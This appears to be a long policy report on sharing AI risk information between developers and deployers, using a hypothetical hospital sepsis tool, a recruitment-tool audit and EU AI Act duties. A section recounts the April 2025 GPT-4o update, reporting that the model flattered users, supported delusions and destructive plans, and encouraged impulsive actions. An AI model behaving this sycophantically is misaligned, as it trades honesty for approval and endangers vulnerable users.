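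Device makers doubt that AI needs new arrangements. The FDA asked for comments on subjects including monitoring triggers and response protocols (RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). In reply, the trade association AdvaMed opposed building "new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI", and a second association pointed out that manufacturers must already handle complaints and monitor feedback (RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Using existing systems would avoid duplicated work. But a complaints system depends on someone noticing a fault, and a nurse who never receives an alarm may not know there is anything to report. A fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70% would appear only if somebody counted the missed cases.

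### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through the whole cycle in about a week when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It published two accounts of the episode that make its reasoning at each step unusually clear, though both are self-reported.

OpenAI updated the model to make its personality more intuitive and effective. The update combined several changes, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, they seem to have weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

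OpenAI's usual pre-release tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers said the model seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because flattery tends to raise the approval that such a trial measures.

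OpenAI released the update on 25 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon complained that the model praised almost any idea uncritically, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described reports that it had supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

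Late on 27 April, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The software developer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

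In that second account, OpenAI set out changes to its release process. It would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when test results were good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its release tests, and invite some users to try new versions early. The company had said little about this update in advance, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

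The review was fast because anyone could see the fault in a single conversation, hundreds of millions of people were using the model, and OpenAI still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. The sepsis tool has neither of the first two advantages. When it misses a case, it gives no alarm, just as it gives none for a healthy patient, and a hospital with ten cases a month has few chances to notice the fault.

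### What developers and hospitals do in practice

Developers' written policies barely cover looking for new risks after release. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies on having a process to identify new kinds of risk once a model is in use, and 9 got 10% or less. A score of 0% means the policy never mentions the subject, and 10% means it barely does. Meta and Cohere scored highest, with 50% each.

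Scores were similar for feeding newly discovered risks back into the company's risk assessment. Ten companies got 10% or less, while Meta got 75% for committing to design new tests for newly identified threats. Even Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out an entire threat scenario, so it could miss a model that makes one difficult step much easier.

These scores measure written promises about catastrophic risks. A company may do more than its policy requires, as OpenAI did when it graded real ChatGPT traffic after four releases, or it may do less. Policies also change, and Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%, has since replaced the version that the researchers assessed. But outsiders have little besides a company's policy from which to judge whether it will look for unexpected risks next year, and most of the policies barely cover the subject.

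There is less evidence from hospitals. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and early testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, but the finding does not support so strong a claim, because the studies may have ended soon after launch or left out routine arrangements.

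The result also seems to conflict with the national survey described earlier, in which 79% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored models after implementation. Both could be true, because a data team can track a model's accuracy for years without asking nurses whether the alarms help. Such a team would miss most of what NIST calls human factors.

### Late outcomes, private records and diffuse harms

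Review is slow when the facts of a case become known late. A hospital may know within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a growth that a doctor misses during a colonoscopy can take years to become a detectable cancer. By then the developer may have replaced the software several times, in which case the finding will apply to a version that is no longer in use.

Some outcomes are never recorded. Suppose the tool catches 70 of 100 sepsis cases and doctors eventually recognise 20 of the other 30. The records then contain only 90 cases, so the tool appears to have caught 78% of cases rather than 70%. A reviewer who compares this with the company's figure of 80% would see almost no decline.

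Finding every missed case takes a lot of time. In the earlier example of a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, the tool raises no alarm for 886 of every 1,000 patients, and four of those 886 have sepsis. At ten minutes per record, clinicians would need almost 150 hours to check them all. Checking a random tenth would take about 15 hours, but would probably find none of the four. Focusing on patients who later went to intensive care or received antibiotics would also take less time than checking everyone, but could miss patients with sepsis whom nobody treated.

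Rao and colleagues found barriers across all six categories of monitoring, including limited money and staff, a lack of trusted standards, poor access to information about models, the pace of change, and weak incentives. Participants reported that customers may not want to pay for monitoring and that organisations have little reason to disclose incidents. Some participants also struggled to hire people who could decide what to measure.

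Privacy limits what a review can use. An investigator may need a patient's age, diagnosis, ward and times of treatment, which together can identify someone even without a name. Removing these details protects the patient but makes it harder to check whether the tool fails for a small group, such as people on dialysis. Hospitals can share totals instead of individual records, and investigators can often use these to detect a decline in the tool's performance but can seldom explain it.

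Other harms are spread too thinly to look like incidents. If each of the 98 false alarms per 1,000 patients in that hospital took a nurse five minutes, the alarms would use up about eight hours of nursing time, and other patients would wait a little longer for pain relief or help with eating. No single delay would justify an incident report. The hospital could detect the effect only by comparing wards with and without the tool on measures unrelated to sepsis, and it would have to suspect the effect first.

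Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor a system. Workshop participants raised this question, and also asked who should fix problems and how to avoid passing the burden to users. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For the sepsis tool, the hospital has the data on patients' outcomes and the company can repair the software, so each needs the other to complete a review.

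## What developers and deployers know, and why it does not reach the other side

The company that developed the sepsis tool and the hospital that uses it know very different things about it, and they can answer several questions about its risks only by combining what they know.

### Who knows what

| Subject | What the company knows | What the hospital knows | Question that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
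| Patients | Whose records it used for training | Who is on its wards now | Did the tool learn from patients like these? |
| Errors | Which test cases the tool missed, and in what circumstances | Which of its own patients had sepsis | Do the local misses follow a known pattern? |
| Working practice | How recent its designers assumed the readings would be | When nurses actually enter them | Do alarms come too late to help? |
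| Changes | What the next update will alter | What it has changed in its own software and routines | Will the update work with the local changes? |
| Experience | Problems at other hospitals | Its own incidents and near misses | Is a local fault present everywhere? |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division for AI in general. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while the organisations that use the models understand that use best but may not know about the limitations. Firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose sit between the two, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The paper is a legal analysis, with funding from Microsoft, and does not measure how much companies tell each other.

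The developer and the deployer are both needed to fill in the cause, likelihood, safeguard, residual risk and owner in the sample line of the sepsis tool's risk register.

The likelihood is a good example. Suppose the company has tested the tool with artificially delayed readings, and found that it misses 20% of sepsis cases when the readings are recent and 50% when they are more than an hour old. The hospital knows that a third of the readings on its night shift are late. If late readings are as common among patients with sepsis as among others, the share of cases that the tool misses at night is

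⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 50% = 30%

This calculation needs both the company's 50% and the hospital's one third, and neither side has both figures. The hospital could instead count missed cases, but by the earlier formula it would need about 137 night-time cases to confirm that the tool misses 30% rather than 20%. With ten sepsis cases a month, a third of them at night, that would take more than three years. Getting the 50% figure from the company's test files would save the hospital most of that time.

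### What the documents leave out

Developers pass on some of what they know. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended uses, how the developer tested it, how well it performs for different groups, and what to be careful about. A system card is usually longer and may also cover the safeguards around the model. Many products also come with instructions for use. The hospital could learn from such documents that the sepsis tool is for adults only, that it caught 80% of cases in tests, and which readings it needs.

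A summary can easily omit the reasoning behind a rating. For example, the company rates the likelihood of a missed alarm at 2 out of 5 because it assumes that nurses enter readings promptly. A hospital that sees only the rating cannot tell which local facts should change it.

The conditions of use may also become too vague to check. The company might write "timely data" in the instructions when its files contain a much more precise assumption, such as that at least 95% of scores use readings less than an hour old. The hospital can monitor the precise version with a simple report from its records system.

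Rejected safeguards are even less likely to appear. Suppose the company designed the tool to withhold its score when the readings were more than an hour old, then dropped the idea because too many test patients got no score. A hospital that doesn't know this may pay its records vendor to build the same safeguard and run into the same problem. Another hospital, with very few late readings, might have wanted the safeguard but never learned that it was possible.

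The documents may also give a support address but no risk owner, so the hospital can report a fault but doesn't know who at the company can declare the tool unsafe.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on what they publish, using 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models as of mid-2025. The table gives some of the results that matter most to an organisation building on such a model.

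| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Which risk each of those safeguards addresses | 5 |
| Results of its own risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the risk tests | 1 |

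All 13 companies therefore set out what customers may not do, but only three publish evidence that their safeguards work. If the sepsis company used one of these models to summarise patients' records, it could probably copy a list of hazards into its own register, but it would rarely find enough information to rate the residual risk.

The companies disclosed even less about what happens after release. On average, they met 25% of the criteria for data on how people use the model and 29% of those for its impact, which include who uses it and in which products. Six companies scored zero on usage data. Developers disclose little partly because they don't have the information. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and scored at least 80% in both areas, reported that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what.

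Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This exaggerates the decline, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and the team made some of the others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The index measures only public disclosure. A large customer may learn much more under a confidentiality agreement, but a patient, a regulator or a small hospital usually has to rely on what is public.

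### A risk assessment meets a real workplace

Information can go missing even when both sides cooperate. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an audit of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews job applicants by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Other organisations already used it, but nobody outside the company that supplied it had checked it against the EU's AI Act, which treats recruitment as a high-risk use of AI.

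The team diagrammed every step in the decision, showing the information that went in, the person or software that acted on it, the result, and who was responsible. For the tool, they used the developer's documents, a live demonstration and four interviews, two with the developer's representatives and two with municipal employees who had encountered the tool when applying for jobs elsewhere. For the municipality's existing process, they read the internal guidelines and interviewed ten people, including recruiters, technical staff and managers. They then combined the diagrams to see how the tool would fit into the existing process.

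The researchers looked for possible problems before reading the developer's risk assessment, so they could compare their findings with the developer's. The developer had found many of the same problems, but had concentrated on the accuracy and fairness of the scoring models. Its assessment did not assign some responsibilities and omitted some residual risks.

One gap was that the developer's tests and risk management did not fully cover scoring by people. When the software did not score an interview, the developer sent it to outside human assessors, who read the whole interview. The software scored each translated answer separately, with no other information about the applicant, which limited the scope for discrimination. The developer's statistical tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models. The recruiter's screen did not show whether a score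 came from a person or a model.

Another gap concerned automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. Recruiters could open each answer but could not change a score, so accepting the ranking took much less work than challenging it. The developer said the tool only supported recruiters and did not make decisions. Brännström and colleagues observe that this statement promotes human oversight but also shifts responsibility to the customer.

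How much automation bias matters depends on how the municipality uses the tool, which only the municipality can decide. It could use the tool to filter applicants and then discard the scores, show the scores beside the recruiters' own, or replace video interviews with the tool. If the tool is only a filter, later stages of recruitment continue as before, but if it replaces the interviews, recruiters choose from a list that the tool alone has produced. A single rating for automation bias in the developer's register could not be right for all three uses.

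Three months later, the municipality reported that it had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines to its hiring process. The researchers examined the tool before the municipality used it, and confidentiality kept them from quoting the developer's assessment or listing every gap. They were also testing their own method, and one of them co-owns the auditing firm. The gaps they describe are specific enough to be credible, but a single case can't establish how common such gaps are. Finding them took 14 interviews and a team of specialists, which many deployers could not afford for every tool they buy.

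### Why the information stays where it is

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know about risks its suppliers have built in. A supplier may know about a risk and not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not know that it has created one. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' components work together, and appear only when the system is in use.

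Each reason calls for a different response. A duty to disclose would make the company share its test with delayed readings, but nobody can disclose a risk they haven't noticed. If the tool fails only when the records vendor sends blood results in hourly batches, the company and the vendor could each hand over all their files, and none of the files would describe the problem. To find it, someone would have to test the two products together or watch them in use on the ward.

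Information is harder to pass on when the supply chain is long. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see who is doing what. The hospital knows its records vendor, and the vendor knows the sepsis company. But the firm that built the general-purpose model behind the tool's summaries may not know that the hospital uses it, in which case it cannot warn the hospital when the model changes.

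Outsiders can trace only some of the links between developers and deployers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI supply chains often come with little documentation of which organisations depend on which. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations. It points out that public documents omit private deals, so even a map this large may not include a hospital's contract with a supplier.

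Attitudes inside companies matter too. Widder and Nafus interviewed AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that preventing harm was not their responsibility, or not in their power, and belonged to someone earlier or later in the chain. This is partly reasonable, because modern software combines many modules by different people, and an engineer who writes a module to detect missing values can't foresee every hospital that will use it. But the engineer does know what the module assumes about its input, and could write that down for the next person.

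Companies sometimes withhold information deliberately. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, identifies commercial secrecy as one source of the opacity that makes it hard to hold anyone to account. It adds that some organisations benefit when nobody is answerable and have little wish to change this. The interviews, unlike the papers, also showed that some practitioners were unaware of accountability standards or never dealt with them. A company may therefore fail to pass on an assessment because nobody there knows that it should.

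Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that, in some arrangements, no amount of effort can make anyone accountable. Their main example is an autonomous agent whose operator nobody could identify. The argument applies less well to the sepsis tool, because the company and the hospital know each other and can name the people responsible in a contract.

Fear of liability discourages both sides from sharing what they know. According to Wan and colleagues, companies may publish tests of what their models can do because good results attract customers, whereas publishing risks could lead to lawsuits. A company has particular reason to withhold a record of the safeguards it rejected, since a patient's lawyer could present it as proof that the company knew of the danger. The hospital similarly worries about liability if it sends the company a frank account of a missed case.

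Privacy and confidentiality also limit what each side can share. The hospital can't freely send patient records to the company. The company may have promised its other customers not to discuss their incidents, which would make it hard to tell this hospital that a similar ward elsewhere had trouble with late readings. It could pass on the lesson without naming the other hospital, but if it has only a few customers, they might guess which one it was.

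Companies under similar pressures differ widely in how much they disclose. The three highest scores in the transparency index went to IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers may ask for more transparency because they take on some of the model's risks themselves. But Amazon, which they put in the same group, scored only 39, so demand from business customers is not enough. Still, one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses, which is hard to accept given the top three scores.

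### Whether deployers can use what they receive

A complete risk register is of little use to a hospital that has nobody to check it against local practice. Nong and colleagues studied this with a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. According to a University of Minnesota summary, 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy, but only 44% did so for bias.

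The figures for 2024 look better. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI checked it for accuracy and 74% checked it for bias. Some of the increase may come from how researchers counted. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, for example, counts a hospital as evaluating its models only if it evaluated most or all of them using data from its own hospital or health system. The "most or all" threshold matters because far fewer hospitals in the 2024 survey monitored all or most of their models than monitored at least one.

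According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, Nong's team suggested that a hospital might not evaluate its models thoroughly because of cost, a lack of technical skill, a lack of financial incentive, an underestimate of the possible harm, or a belief that nobody requires it. Better documents from the developer would help with the last two, but the hospital would still need money to hire a statistician.

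Meanwhile, hospitals have more AI to evaluate. In the 2025 survey, 77% used generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes, up from 32% a year earlier. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) also reports that hospitals with at least one use for AI had about nine on average, out of the 16 the survey listed. A third of hospitals used it to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses, much like the summaries in the sepsis example.

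About half of the hospitals with AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing new instructions for them. If they are right, many hospitals are making changes that the original developer never assessed and may not hear about.

A developer with a warning to pass on may also struggle to find the right person, because most hospitals make several bodies accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Besides the committees mentioned earlier, 60% of hospitals named division or department leaders (HIT Consultant, 2025). A warning sent to one may not reach the others.

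### How much passes between the two sides

Developers do have ways to pass on what they know. HTI-1, a US federal rule issued in December 2023, went well beyond a voluntary model card. It required vendors of certified health records software to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool that the vendor supplied. These included the tool's purpose, the uses to avoid, the data behind it, how well it performed in outside tests, and how often the developer would update it. Vendors also had to analyse the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they managed them.

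For the sepsis tool, such a list would answer many of the hospital's questions, and it has a place for results on local data. It includes the developer's contact details, but not the owner of each risk, the reason for a rating, or the safeguards the developer rejected. At 31 facts per tool, a hospital with nine tools would have 279 to read. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in its rules for records software. A hospital can ask a supplier for the same 31 facts before signing a contract, whether or not a federal rule requires them.

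Few developers and deployers seem to share a risk assessment that both keep up to date and that names an owner for each risk. The evidence is indirect. The recruitment audit found unassigned responsibilities in one developer's assessment, and Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way for organisations to divide responsibilities. The hospital surveys measure whether hospitals test and monitor their models, but a hospital can do both without sending the results to the developer. Some private contracts may well provide for a shared register, but outsiders would not know.

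Developers and deployers can each do careful work that never reaches the other. Suppose a hospital raises its night-shift rating for a missed alarm to 4, but nobody tells the company that sells the tool. The company's register will still have a 2, and the company will use that rating when it sells the tool to the next hospital.

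## What the law requires each side to pass on

The European Union's AI Act will require developers and deployers to exchange some of the missing information, but it does not oblige a developer to give an ordinary deployer the risk assessment itself. The main duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that already need an independent safety check, as many medical devices do, and would probably cover the sepsis tool. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and welfare decisions, so it would cover the interview tool that the municipality considered.

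### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

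The table follows the information from article to article, using the Act's word "provider" for the developer.

| Article | What passes, and to whom | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Nothing directly; the provider assesses and reduces risks | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Instructions for use, from provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 25(2) | Documents and technical access, from the first provider to a new one | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
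| 25(4) | Information and help, from supplier to provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Risks and incidents, from deployer to provider and authorities | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 27 | A fundamental rights assessment, from some deployers to an authority | 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
| 72 | Evidence from use, from deployers and other sources to the provider | 2 August 2026, on paper | 2 August 2026, on paper |
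| 73 | Serious incidents, from provider to authority | 2 August 2026, on paper | 2 August 2026, on paper |

Many systems will not have to meet the high-risk requirements even after these dates, because the amended Article 111 exempts any system that was on the market before its group's date, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so if the company sells the sepsis tool to one hospital before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling the same design to others without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys the tool in 2029 should therefore ask when the first copy was sold. The rule also gives the company a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the tool safer.

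The duties for medical devices may shrink further. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in those areas. This power does not cover Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties.

### What the deployer receives

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr's (2026) paper for the think tank CERRE, summarises this process as identifying, analysing, estimating, evaluating and reducing known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also consider risks found through monitoring after release. The "done-once-and-forget" assessment that Lu and colleagues found among Australian researchers would therefore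 not meet the requirement.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying adequate technical information. The sepsis company's legal duty therefore includes warning hospitals that late readings make the tool less accurate. The company cannot buy more computers for the night shift, so that remedy is left to the hospital.

The results of this work go into the technical documentation. Under Article 11, the documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that check products before sale. Article 11 does not list deployers, who instead receive the instructions for use that Article 13 requires.

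| What the hospital needs for its own register | Does Article 13 require it? |
|---|---|
| Known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the tool may endanger patients | Yes |
| Accuracy in tests, and anything known to affect it | Yes |
| The readings the tool needs | Yes, where appropriate |
| Safeguards that staff have to operate | Yes |
| Ratings of likelihood and severity, with the reasons for them | No |
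| Safeguards that the company tried and rejected | No |
| The owner of each risk | No, only the provider's contact details |

A demanding regulator could use the second row to require a good deal of information. In the earlier example, the company's own tests showed that the tool misses 50% of sepsis cases when readings are late. That makes late readings a known circumstance that affects accuracy, so the instructions should mention them. It is less clear whether the instructions must include the 50% figure, which the hospital needs to work out its own night-time risk.

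Two other articles come close to giving deployers the provider's assessment. Article 26 requires deployers to use the Article 13 information when they assess risks to personal data, but this adds nothing to what the instructions contain. Article 27 allows a deployer that must assess effects on fundamental rights to rely, in similar cases, on an impact assessment the provider has already made. It does not require the provider to share that assessment, so the deployer can use it only if the provider chooses to release it or a contract requires its release.

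The text therefore supports the finding, though the finding matters less where the instructions are good. A hospital could do a lot with precise conditions of use and honestly reported accuracy figures. But it still could not tell which assumptions a rating depends on, so it would not know when a local fact had made one of them false.

### What the deployer sends back

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's side. A hospital would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It would also have to monitor the tool and report what it finds, under rules that become stricter as the matter becomes more serious:

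- It informs the provider about ordinary monitoring results "where relevant".
- If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it informs the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspends use.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it informs the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

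The late readings on the night shift fit these rules badly. If the instructions require readings less than an hour old, the hospital is not using the tool as instructed, so the duty to report a suspected risk does not clearly apply. The hospital has to correct its practice, but it could do so without telling the company, whose register would keep its rating of 2. If the instructions ask only for "timely data", the hospital may well be following them, and the duty to report is easier to establish. But the hospital would then also have to switch the tool off, which gives a ward that depends on it a reason to decide that the problem is minor.

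The law also largely leaves near misses to the hospital's judgement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires an actual result such as death, serious harm to health, or a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights. If the tool doesn't raise an alert but a nurse recognises the sepsis in time, the case doesn't meet that definition.

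Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for problems that take a long time to detect. By the earlier calculation, a hospital may need nearly 14 months to confirm a ten-point fall in the tool's detection rate. If it deletes each log after six months, it will have lost more than half of the evidence by then.

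Under the post-market monitoring rules on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively collect and analyse evidence about the system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Deployers have only a looser duty, under Article 26, to supply it. If the hospital decides that its monthly figures are not relevant, the company has little basis in the Act for demanding them.

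The EU originally planned a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, a hospital that runs AI tools from nine suppliers may receive nine different requests for data. The guidance and template are due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

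Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Secure Privacy, a compliance software firm, lists the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 when someone has died, and 2 for widespread or especially severe incidents. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. In the 2024 text, providers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, because device law already has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

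Providers must also pass information back to hospitals in some cases. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must correct or withdraw it and, where applicable, inform deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem. A hospital would therefore hear about a confirmed fault, but not necessarily that three other hospitals have raised their rating for the same risk.

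### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Only Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to write their own risk assessment. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. The hospital would probably not need an assessment for the sepsis tool, because the tool is high-risk as a medical device and not under Annex III. The municipality would need one for the interview tool.

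Before first use, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system may affect. It also sets out the specific harms those groups might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harms occur. If any of this information changes, the deployer has to update it. The recruitment tool's developer could not supply local facts of this kind, such as whether the municipality would use the tool as a first filter or in place of interviews.

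The deployer has to base its list of harms on the information the provider supplies under Article 13, so vague instructions lead to a vague assessment. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but no rule requires it to send them to the provider. The interview company could have 50 municipal customers that have each carefully described how its tool might harm applicants, and receive none of those assessments.

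The Omnibus made the assessment easier to write but did not add to what either side learns from the other. A deployer can now refer to its data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The 2024 Act already required the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, to develop a template questionnaire, and the template must now allow for such references where relevant.

### Whether monitoring duties already apply

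According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026 to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. If so, the sepsis company should already have a monitoring system that complies with the Act.

The wording supports this reading. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. The 2024 text set August 2027 as the date for Annex I products and all "corresponding obligations", which would have included monitoring. The Omnibus replaced that passage with one covering only Chapter III. It therefore seems to have brought these two duties forward by a year, although the amendment was meant to give companies more time.

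In practice, though, Articles 72 and 73 have almost nothing to apply to. Article 6, which sets the rules for which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market, so a sepsis tool on sale today is exempt until at least 2 August 2028. A&O Shearman's July 2026 guide for companies, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, names transparency towards users as the main new duty for August 2026 and does not list Articles 72 and 73 among the duties starting then.

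Digital Policy Alert is therefore probably right about the formal date, but a hospital is unlikely to receive any information as a result of these duties yet. A regulator could interpret the exemption more strictly, so a company with a new device has some reason to prepare for that.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can gain much stronger rights to information by becoming a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The company that first sold the system then stops being the provider of that particular system and has to help the new provider.

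The 2024 Act already required this help in general terms. The Omnibus spelled out what it includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

It also added fines for breaking the rule. Under the Act, these can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A provider's obligations include risk management, so the documentation should reveal much of the original assessment, although the first provider can still protect its trade secrets.

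Retraining the sepsis tool on the hospital's own records would count as a substantial modification if the company did not plan for it in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and the retraining affects compliance or changes the tool's purpose. The hospital would then be entitled to information about the tool's failure modes, but it would also take on all the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment. If the company had planned for local retraining, as Epic did when it let hospitals adjust the second version of its sepsis model, the hospital would remain a deployer and receive only instructions. A hospital that runs the tool exactly as supplied needs to know its failure modes just as much, but Article 25(2) does not entitle it to that information.

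The first provider owes no help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The sepsis company could not use this exception, because its tool is high-risk from the start. The maker of a general chatbot could use it by including a sentence to that effect in its terms of use. If a hospital then turned the chatbot into a tool for diagnosing patients, the hospital would have a provider's full duties and no right to the chatbot maker's help.

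The exception is defensible, since a company that has forbidden a use should not have to pay for the paperwork when someone ignores the ban. But a ban is easy to write, and companies that expect few high-risk customers have a strong reason to include one. Organisations will probably either choose suppliers that permit high-risk use or repurpose a chatbot without the documents that would show how it fails.

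### Chains with several suppliers

The sepsis company also depends on suppliers, such as the maker of the general-purpose model that writes its summaries. Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement covers models, tools, services and components. Free and open-source ones are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The fines for breaching Article 25(2) also apply to Article 25(4). The hospital is not a party to any of these agreements.

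In a CERRE project, Schnurr examines how this could work when the supplier has suppliers of its own. CERRE's members include regulators and technology companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or comments, though the views are Schnurr's. Suppose the sepsis company uses the model through a cloud service. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and each supplier, so on its face the company needs separate agreements with the cloud service and the model's maker. The company may have no dealings with the maker, which may not know that the sepsis tool exists.

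An AI agent makes this even harder. If the tool searched the web for treatment guidelines while running, the search company would become a supplier for a few seconds, which is too short a time to sign an agreement. The open-source exception does not obviously help either, because free services seldom have an open-source licence.

Schnurr recommends that information follow existing contracts instead. The model's maker would inform the cloud service, which would inform the sepsis company. Duties under Article 25(4) would arise only for suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out use in high-risk systems unless they knew of that use and had accepted it. This would keep the number of agreements manageable and stop rules for medical AI from applying to every web service.

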